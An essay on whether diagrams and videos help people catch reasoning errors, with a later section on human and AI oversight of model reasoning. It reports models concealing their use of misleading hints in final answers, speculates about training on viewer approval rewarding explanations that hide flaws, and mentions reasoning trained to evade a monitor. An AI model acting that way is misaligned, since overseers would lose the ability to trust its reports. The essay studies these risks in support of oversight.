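In 1953 Paul Curry, an amateur magician, devised a puzzle with four pieces. One is a right triangle 8 squares wide and 3 high, another is a right triangle 5 wide and 2 high, and the other two are stepped shapes covering 7 and 8 squares. Together they seem to form a right triangle 13 squares wide and 5 high. Rearranged, they seem to form the same triangle with a one-square hole in it.

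Suppose a model used the missing square puzzle to argue that rearranging a shape can change its area. An animation of the pieces sliding into their new places would make the argument look sound, even if every movement were accurate. But the pieces cover 12 + 5 + 7 + 8 = 32 squares, while a triangle 13 wide and 5 high covers 32.5, so the pieces can't form that triangle.

Neither arrangement is a triangle, because the long sloping edge bends where the two triangular pieces meet. The larger piece has a gradient of 3/8, or 0.375, and the smaller one has a gradient of 2/5, or 0.4. In the first arrangement, they meet 8 squares across and 3 up, where a straight edge would be 3.08 up, so the edge bends slightly inward and the figure's area is half a square less than a true triangle's. In the second, they meet 5 across and 2 up, where a straight edge would be 1.92 up, so the edge bends outward and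 the figure encloses half a square more than a true triangle. The second figure therefore encloses one square more than the first, which is the area of the hole.

If the squares are 1 cm wide, the edge is less than a millimetre out of line in both figures. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, point out that people represent angles and lengths in broad categories and so miss finer distinctions in a diagram. Drawing the puzzle more precisely wouldn't help, because even a perfect drawing has the bend. Writing the two gradients beside the edge would help, and so would laying one outline over the other, which reveals a long sliver with an area of exactly one square. Whoever makes the display would have to suspect the edge before thinking to do either.

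### A drawing that supplies the false step

A well-known false proof shows that every triangle has two equal sides:

1. Take any triangle ABC. Draw the line that halves the angle at A, and the line that crosses the middle of BC at a right angle. They meet at O.
2. From O, draw perpendiculars to the lines AB and AC, meeting them at R and Q.
3. O is equally far from both lines, so the triangles ARO and AQO match, and AR = AQ.
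4. O is also equally far from B and C, so the triangles ROB and QOC match, and RB = QC.
5. Therefore AB = AR + RB = AQ + QC = AC.

The first four steps are sound. But unless AB and AC are already equal, O lies outside the triangle, on the far side of BC. If AB is 8 and AC is 6, for example, AR and AQ are both 7, and RB and QC are both 1. R is on AB, but Q is 1 unit beyond C, so AB is 7 + 1, while AC is 7 − 1. The drawing that usually comes with the proof hides this by putting O inside the triangle, with R on AB and Q on AC, which makes step 5 look like simple addition.

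Here, unlike in the puzzle, a careful drawing exposes the error. The text never says where O is, so a program that draws the figure has to choose a position. If it calculates O from the three corners, O will be outside the triangle, and a viewer can see that Q is not on the side. The drawing will repeat the mistake if the program instead puts O wherever seems to fit the argument.

Someone who reads only the text may well imagine O inside the triangle and make the same mistake, but she can still ask whether any step proves that Q lies between A and C. Someone who sees the picture is less likely to ask, because Q already appears to lie there.

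### What motion adds and what it costs

Both examples work on a printed page. Animation can also show change over time, and Tversky and colleagues reviewed research on whether it helps people learn how complex systems work. They propose that a graphic should match the structure of the idea it conveys, which favours animation for ideas about change. But viewers must also be able to perceive the graphic accurately, and many animations are too fast or too complex for that. Even great painters got the legs of galloping horses wrong before photography could freeze the motion.

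"Animation: can it facilitate?" (Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt, 2002) concluded that most of animation's apparent successes came from unfair comparisons. In one study, pupils learned the Pythagorean theorem better from a continuous animation than from a still graphic, but only the animation showed all the intermediate movements. In other studies, only the animation group could interact with the display or had to predict what would happen, and both help people learn even without animation.

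*Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) reached a more favourable result. It combined 76 comparisons from 26 studies, leaving out those in which the content clearly differed or the animation was more than minimally interactive. The table gives the results as d, the difference between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, with positive values favouring animation. This d is different from the d′ used for sensitivity.

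| What the comparison tested | Comparisons | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 76 | 0.37 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Learning a physical procedure | 5 | 1.06 | 0.72 to 1.40 |
| Learning facts and concepts | 40 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.57 |
| Solving problems | 31 | 0.24 | 0.04 to 0.44 |
| Animation used only as decoration | 17 | −0.05 | −0.37 to 0.27 |

A d of 0.37 means that the average person in the animation group would score higher than about 64% of those who saw still pictures. In two later meta-analyses, animation also did better, but the effect was only about 0.23. Animation helped least with problem solving, which is probably the closest of these tasks to checking an argument. All these studies measured learning, so they are only indirect evidence about error detection.

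In an animation, each frame disappears, so viewers have to hold earlier information in memory while they take in what comes next. Researchers call this difficulty the transient information effect. In the triangle example from earlier, a video might show a side of 16 cm, clear the screen and use 13 cm in the next scene. A reader who wonders about the 13 can look back up the page, but a viewer has to have remembered the 16, which she had no particular reason to do.

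The viewer also doesn't set the pace, and movement and narration influence where she looks. Tversky and colleagues describe research in which novices studying animated weather maps attended to whatever stood out visually and could not extract the causal information they needed. A narrator who talks about one side of a figure while that side lights up may similarly draw attention away from an error on another side.

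An experiment with a gear mechanism suggests which errors motion might hide. In it, 88 students spent two minutes studying either one picture of the mechanism, four pictures or an animation. The animation group was much better at recognising how each part moved, but the one-picture group was better at recognising how the parts fitted together (d = 1.30 compared with the animation group). If the same is true of checking for errors, an animation should help people notice a part that moves the wrong way, while a still diagram should help them notice one attached in the wrong place. More stills are not necessarily better, since the four-picture group did no better than the animation group on how the parts fitted together and much worse on how they moved.

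Tversky and colleagues recommend letting viewers pause and replay a video that moves too fast, but wrote in 2002 that nobody had yet done the proper experiments. EduTech Wiki's *Multimedia animation* summarises a 2018 talk by R. Ploetzner, who said that dividing an animation into segments is effective but giving users control is much less so. A summary of a talk is weak evidence, but the claim makes sense, because a viewer who hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to press pause. A segmented video stops without her having to act, much as the stepping buttons in Zhou and colleagues' displays divided up a written solution.

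A transcript would let her look back without replaying anything. None of the studies described here tested whether adding a transcript helps people find errors, but some evidence suggests that text has lasting advantages. In experiments that Tversky and colleagues review, people who learned to use a computer program from an animation finished the training faster than others but took longer on the test. A week later, their performance had declined, while people who had studied text had improved.

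### Confidence from watching

Replaying a video may also make people overconfident. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people on how watching someone perform a skill affects people's belief that they could do it too. In the first, about 1,000 people online rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who had watched the trick 20 times rated their chances at 3.91 out of 7, compared with 3.12 for those who had watched it once (d = 0.50). Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made little difference (3.14 versus 3.01).

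The next three experiments compared people's predictions with how well people actually did.

| Skill | Predicted score after 1 and 20 viewings | Actual score after 1 and 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 and 44 | 27 and 21 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 and 4.5 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Playing a tracing game (0 to 100%) | 56 and 68 | 48 and 49 |

In all three experiments, repeated watching significantly raised viewers' predictions of their own performance but didn't significantly change how they performed. Kardas and O'Brien explain that viewers learn what the steps are but not what it feels like to carry them out. This explanation applies less well to an argument, since someone who has followed every step of a proof has understood at least some of it. Still, a viewer who has watched a smooth derivation several times may overestimate her ability to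 catch a mistake in it.

Another research group, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), found a similar effect with a video that taught people nothing. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, they asked people to imagine having to land a small plane because the pilot was incapacitated. Some first watched a silent video of a landing, nearly four minutes long, that didn't show what the pilots' hands were doing. A retired airline pilot called it "100% useless". In the first of two experiments, with 198 people, those who watched it rated their confidence of landing without dying at 37.8 out of 100, compared with 29.4 for the rest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 16 points, so the effect could be very small. Both groups rated the expertise needed at about 4.4 out of 5, which suggests that the video hadn't simply made landing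 look easy.

The two experiments involved 780 people in total. They extend Kardas and O'Brien's finding but do not directly replicate it, because they compared watching a video with not watching one, rather than varying the number of viewings. Later research found that watching subtitled Danish clips could similarly make people overestimate their Danish, although it didn't help them translate any more of what they heard.

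Trying the task briefly seems to reduce the illusion. In Kardas and O'Brien's last experiment, people who watched someone juggle and then held the pins themselves were less inclined to think they had improved. The equivalent for an argument would be to stop the video and ask the viewer to work out the next step. Tversky and colleagues describe a study in which students learning about computer algorithms learned as much from making predictions with still diagrams as others did from watching animations. Prediction also suits error checking, because someone who has just worked out that √169 is 13 will probably notice if the video gives 16.

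### Whether pictures and video persuade

Pictures can affect whether people believe a claim, as well as how confident they are in their own ability. Jordan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged claims that a commodity would rise in price. They rated the claims as more true when a related photograph came with them, although the photograph contained no evidence about the price.

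Video seems to persuade people less than many fear. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political videos with written versions of the same messages. People were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, but video was only slightly better than text at changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

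Video's effect on whether people believe an event took place may not apply to explanations of reasoning. Political clips usually look like recordings, so it is reasonable to treat them as some evidence that an event took place, but an animated theorem doesn't record an event. Video's small effect on attitudes is more relevant, and it suggests that putting a bad argument on video won't by itself make it much more convincing.

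Outside an experiment, though, people may never finish the text. MIT's *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* describes later work in which Wittenberg investigated whether video's advantage comes from capturing and holding attention. An overseer who would give up on a four-page reasoning trace might watch a five-minute video to the end. She would then have more chances to find an error, but she would also be more exposed to a faulty argument she might otherwise have ignored.

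Mathematicians are often wary of relying on pictures, but adding words may make them less so. *On the Persuasiveness of Visual Arguments in Mathematics* (Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, 2009) reports that research mathematicians and successful undergraduates found a visual argument more persuasive when a passage of text described the image. A narrated video normally includes such a description. Viewers are right to find the argument more persuasive if the words help them see why the picture supports the conclusion. But words that only repeat what the picture seems to show make an error harder to doubt, as a narrator of the isosceles proof might do by saying that Q lies on side AC. The study measured persuasiveness, so it can't show which effect is more common.

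It is unclear whether other researchers have repeated either Wittenberg and colleagues' comparison or the one with mathematicians. Both results are therefore less well established than the small advantage of animation for learning, which three meta-analyses support.

### Why intuitiveness can rise when detection gets better or worse

A picture or video can make an explanation easier to follow by reducing how much the viewer has to search, as the map of the Salar de Arizaro does while also exposing the error. It can also do so by hiding the difficult part. Watching the puzzle pieces slide into place is easier than comparing gradients, but viewers don't see the bend in the edge. They might rate both displays as more intuitive than text, so the rise from 3.3 to 3.9 in Ku and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the video made errors easier to find.

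People may also treat the feeling of ease as evidence. Jordan and colleagues asked participants how difficult it was to imagine landing the plane. Among those who had watched the video, people who found this harder were much less confident of surviving (a correlation of −0.57). The link was weak among those who had not watched it (−0.18). The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that watching made people rely more on how easy the task felt.

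If viewers judge explanations in the same way, whether video helps them catch an error will depend on the kind of error. They would reject a video that a contradiction made hard to follow, but they would miss an error more easily than in text if the video remained easy to follow. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds of error and comparing the intuitiveness ratings of people who caught each one with those of people who missed it.

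## What presentation can and cannot do for human oversight

A clearly visible error protects nobody unless someone sees it and does something about it. The case for using visual explanations in oversight depends on five premises:

1. The written reasoning contains the error that matters.
2. The drawing keeps the error.
3. The viewer notices it.
4. The viewer acts on it.
5. All this still works as tasks get harder.

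One weak premise limits how many errors overseers can stop, even if the others are strong. If each of the first four premises held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, overseers would stop only about 41% of errors. Most experiments on visual explanations test only whether viewers notice errors.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Overseers often see a model's answer but not its reasoning trace, and the two can differ. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the traces and answers for words acknowledging the hint.

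| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would find no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases, compared with about 12% for someone reading only the traces. The "trace only" share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models mentioned the hint in both the trace and the answer most often when they followed a professor, at 58.8% of the time.

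These percentages are rough. Search words such as "pattern" and "source" can appear for unrelated reasons, and a long trace is more likely to contain them than a short answer. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without the hint.

All the answers in question were wrong, so any that included their full reasoning must contain a bad step, and a drawing could reveal it. But the drawing wouldn't reveal why the model took that step. If the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, a drawing of it won't either, however clear it is. For example, an overseer might conclude that the model is weak at chemistry when it had actually copied a leaked answer.

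A faithful trace may not be enough either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need separate evidence that a trace reflects the model's computation and that a checker can use it to detect a problem. They asked a DeepSeek model to look for security flaws in code. Interfering with an internal signal linked to its stated reasoning changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection to the verdicts, though the result is borderline (p = 0.051).

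Three OpenAI models then judged the DeepSeek model's analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, yet their majority verdict matched the human label only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

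In one case, the three judges accepted the model's incorrect analysis of a C program that reserves memory for two copies of a piece of text. According to the analysis, a null character, which marks the end of text in C, would make the program reserve too little memory because it stops counting the text's length at the first null character. But copying stops there too, so the space is sufficient.

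A drawing might have helped them, or a person, to see the mistake. Suppose the text is "ab", a null character and then "cd". The program counts two characters and reserves five boxes, exactly enough for two copies of "ab" and a final null character. A diagram made by running the code would show that everything fits, but one drawn from the model's account would show letters spilling out of the last box and would look like good evidence for the false claim.

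Li and colleagues also describe the opposite situation. In a test of whether a false expert opinion had changed a model's answer, an AI monitor correctly identified all 22 cases, but a rule based only on the final answers would have done equally well. They conclude that the evidence supports using the monitor to flag similar cases, but doesn't support showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Viewers might likewise become very good at catching errors in videos that reveal little about how the model works.

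They also point out that information can disappear when a company summarises a trace and again when it writes an explanation for users. Hedges and changes of mind are easily lost. Turning the explanation into a video adds another step, in which software can fix or introduce errors.

### Noticing errors when the model is usually right

Overseers normally know that a system is right most of the time, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) tested 192 people in this position. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it and then answered again. The model's own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right for three of the four questions.

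The average probability that people gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It rose even when the model was wrong, though by less. People ended up 71% correct, but would have been 75% correct if they had copied the model's answers.

Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before questioning the model. They finished 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. Palod and colleagues similarly found that two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But the model was wrong on only one question in four, so even a real benefit on those questions would raise the overall score only slightly.

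The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research. Participants were correct 73% of the time with this guidance and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer.

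Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, but the rise is also partly reasonable. Someone who knows a source is usually right should trust it a little more after an honest search turns up no objection. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it first biased what they looked for.

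No one in these experiments used diagrams or videos, but the participants' way of checking would be risky with those too. A drawing based on a false premise won't contradict it, so someone who treats the lack of a visible conflict as confirmation would become more confident after looking at the drawing, much as these participants did after searching the web.

### Giving people a procedure

How people use a display can matter as much as the display itself. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) gave 65 people the same visual explanation of an AI system playing a strategy game. It was a branching diagram of the moves the system had evaluated, the positions it predicted would follow and its estimated chances of winning. The participants had played such games but had never taken a course in AI.

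The diagrams contained ten known bugs. In one, the system expected its opponent to have two troops of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building to produce them and each building can make only one per round. Anyone who knew the rules could find this error by comparing two parts of the diagram.

Thirty-three participants followed a review procedure based on US Army debriefings. They wrote down what the system had done, why they thought it had done it and what they would change. They then examined the diagram one row at a time, describing each problem. The remaining 32 wrote down only what the system had done, then searched the diagram however they liked.

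| | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a known bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People with the procedure found nearly three times as many bugs. They also reported about twice as many problems, which would have raised their chances of finding bugs even if they had been less careful. But a larger share of their reports was right, so the procedure seems to have improved how they looked as well as increasing how much they reported.

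Even so, they missed more than three quarters of the bugs. They also knew that the system would lose the game and that their job was to find its problems, so they were probably more alert than an overseer usually is. The experiment doesn't show whether the written questions or the row-by-row search helped more.

Alan Fern, who led the project, says in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that good visual tools are "only part of the story". Before his team introduced the procedure, some people did far better than others with the same tools.

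But guidance doesn't always help. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with freelancers, the first 67 participants did slightly worse with the AI-written questions than without them. Experts thought only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Khanna and colleagues' procedure made people explain in their own words a game they understood, while people given the AI-written questions had to research law and surgery, which most of them didn't understand. A procedure may work mainly by getting people to use knowledge they already have.

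### Oversight as a job

Overseers also have to keep checking after the novelty wears off, and they need a way to correct the errors they find. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. The tutors read conversation logs afterwards and commented on how the assistant should have behaved, but they had to skip most of the logs.

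The tutors found the work repetitive, and one said it felt "like a chore". The researchers used their comments to change the assistant only once, so the tutors could rarely tell whether a comment had made any difference. The tutors also had no common standard. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one conversation and seen it the opposite way in another.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors particularly liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with colleagues. These made the work less monotonous and isolating, but the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but somebody has to set the standard. This applies to reasoning errors too, since people can disagree about whether a missing step is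 a mistake or too obvious to write down.

The study was small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. Faas and colleagues studied how the work felt to the tutors, but did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. Still, the findings are a useful warning to anyone planning oversight by video. Watching a five-minute video of each of the 2,493 interactions would take about 208 hours, or 26 hours per tutor, on top of teaching and marking. A diagram that takes a few seconds to scan would suit this kind of work better.

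### AI models as checkers

AI models can check far more reasoning than people have time to review. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for the first false step in 237 solutions to difficult physics problems. Three other leading models had written the solutions, and none of the errors were planted. Physicists and a separate group of AI models labelled the errors, and the lead author settled disagreements.

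The checkers scored 63.7% on average when they weren't given the right answer. This score is the average of the share of faulty solutions a checker flagged and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing would give 50%. The best checker, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 84.4%. It flagged 72.6% of the faulty solutions and only 3.9% of the sound ones, a d′ of about 2.4. People in Lim and colleagues' experiment reached a similar d′, but on much easier problems.

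The checkers were much worse at locating errors. On average, they named the exact first false step in only 26.1% of the faulty solutions. Human annotators also find this difficult. In a pilot, pairs agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step.

Like people, the checkers relied heavily on the conclusion when judging the reasoning. Giving them the right answer raised the share of errors they detected by about 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. It did not clearly help when the solution's answer was right but its reasoning contained an error, although there were only 24 such solutions, and most of their errors did not affect the main argument.

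The researchers also told the checkers that a faulty solution's wrong answer was the known correct one. Fable 5 then flagged only 19.2% of these solutions, compared with 83.3% when it was given no answer. Seven checkers had together identified the exact first false step in 177 earlier cases, but when given the false answer, they passed the solution in 98 of them. Answer keys can also be flawed without any deception. The researchers found incorrect or physically defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

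An AI checker therefore cannot replace independent evidence. Nobody has tested people with diagrams or videos on the same physics solutions, so it is unclear whether they or the AI checkers would find more errors. But only the AI checkers could realistically read every solution from a heavily used model. Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better checkers, and note that once a checker may be better than people, agreement with human labels can no longer prove that it works. Its findings would then have to be tested another way, such as by running an alleged attack on a piece of software.

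### Certifying a proof and understanding it

Mathematics already has a test that a confident tone or an attractive layout doesn't affect. People or AI models can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, precisely enough for a program to check every step.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced a proof with a complete Lean version. PSI found the proof with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The result implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

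Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. The new proof has a Lean certificate, which establishes that the theorem is true, and experts have also read and understood it. Mathematicians who understand the proof can also see why the theorem is true and which of the proof's ideas they might use elsewhere.

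A proof can be certified well before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate, but apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, found it "impossible to read" without AI help.

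The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. A proof can also be too long to check by eye. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 201 days to read at one line per second without a break.

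Once a theorem has been certified, a video can help people understand the proof. A mistake in the video may mislead them, but it won't cast doubt on the theorem. Explaining certified theorems is probably a better use of video than asking viewers to decide whether a long proof is valid.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to check that this statement means what mathematicians intended. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and drawing a few small cases might reveal a badly chosen definition. Most oversight doesn't involve theorems, though, and Lean can't certify that a hint will help a particular student or that an X-ray shows pneumonia.

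### If viewers' approval became the reward

Developers could train a model to make explanatory videos by rewarding it when viewers approve of them. No study seems to have tested this, so the effects can only be inferred. The reward would encourage sound reasoning as long as viewers could recognise it, but it would also encourage anything that kept them from noticing a fault.

In Ku and colleagues' experiment, all 15 people approved the flawed text, but only six approved the flawed video. If each approval counted as one point, the text would score 15 and the video 6. Training on such scores would push a model towards videos that hide flaws as the text did. In the earlier triangle example, a rough sketch with 16 cm written on the third side would probably win more approval than a scale drawing that looks obviously wrong. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because training would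 favour whatever scored higher.

The evidence that training on approval makes wrong text more convincing is disputed, so it is little help in estimating how large this effect would be. Yeadon and colleagues cite a closer parallel, in which training a model against an AI monitor led to reasoning that evaded the monitor. Developers could reduce the risk by rewarding reasoning only when an independent check finds it correct, and by using a separate program, not trained on approval, to draw the visual explanations.

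### Where visual checking is still useful

Visual explanations can help people decide whether to adopt a system. Oregon State University describes a neural network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. An explanation tool developed by Fuxin Li, a computer scientist there, showed that the network relied partly on a large letter R that marks the right side of the image. Someone without medical training can see that the letter isn't a sign of disease, and finding this flaw once could keep a bad system from being used on thousands of X-rays.

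Drawings are also worth using to catch the errors of direction, order and size discussed earlier, as long as they include some information from a source other than the model's explanation.

People could also use graphs to review reasoning that an AI checker has flagged. A graph can show the suspect step with the earlier steps it depends on, so the reviewer doesn't have to search the whole trace. But the checker may flag the wrong step. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their checkers the correct answer, the checkers flagged a step after the first false one in 34.7% of the faulty solutions, so a reviewer would do well to start before the flagged step.
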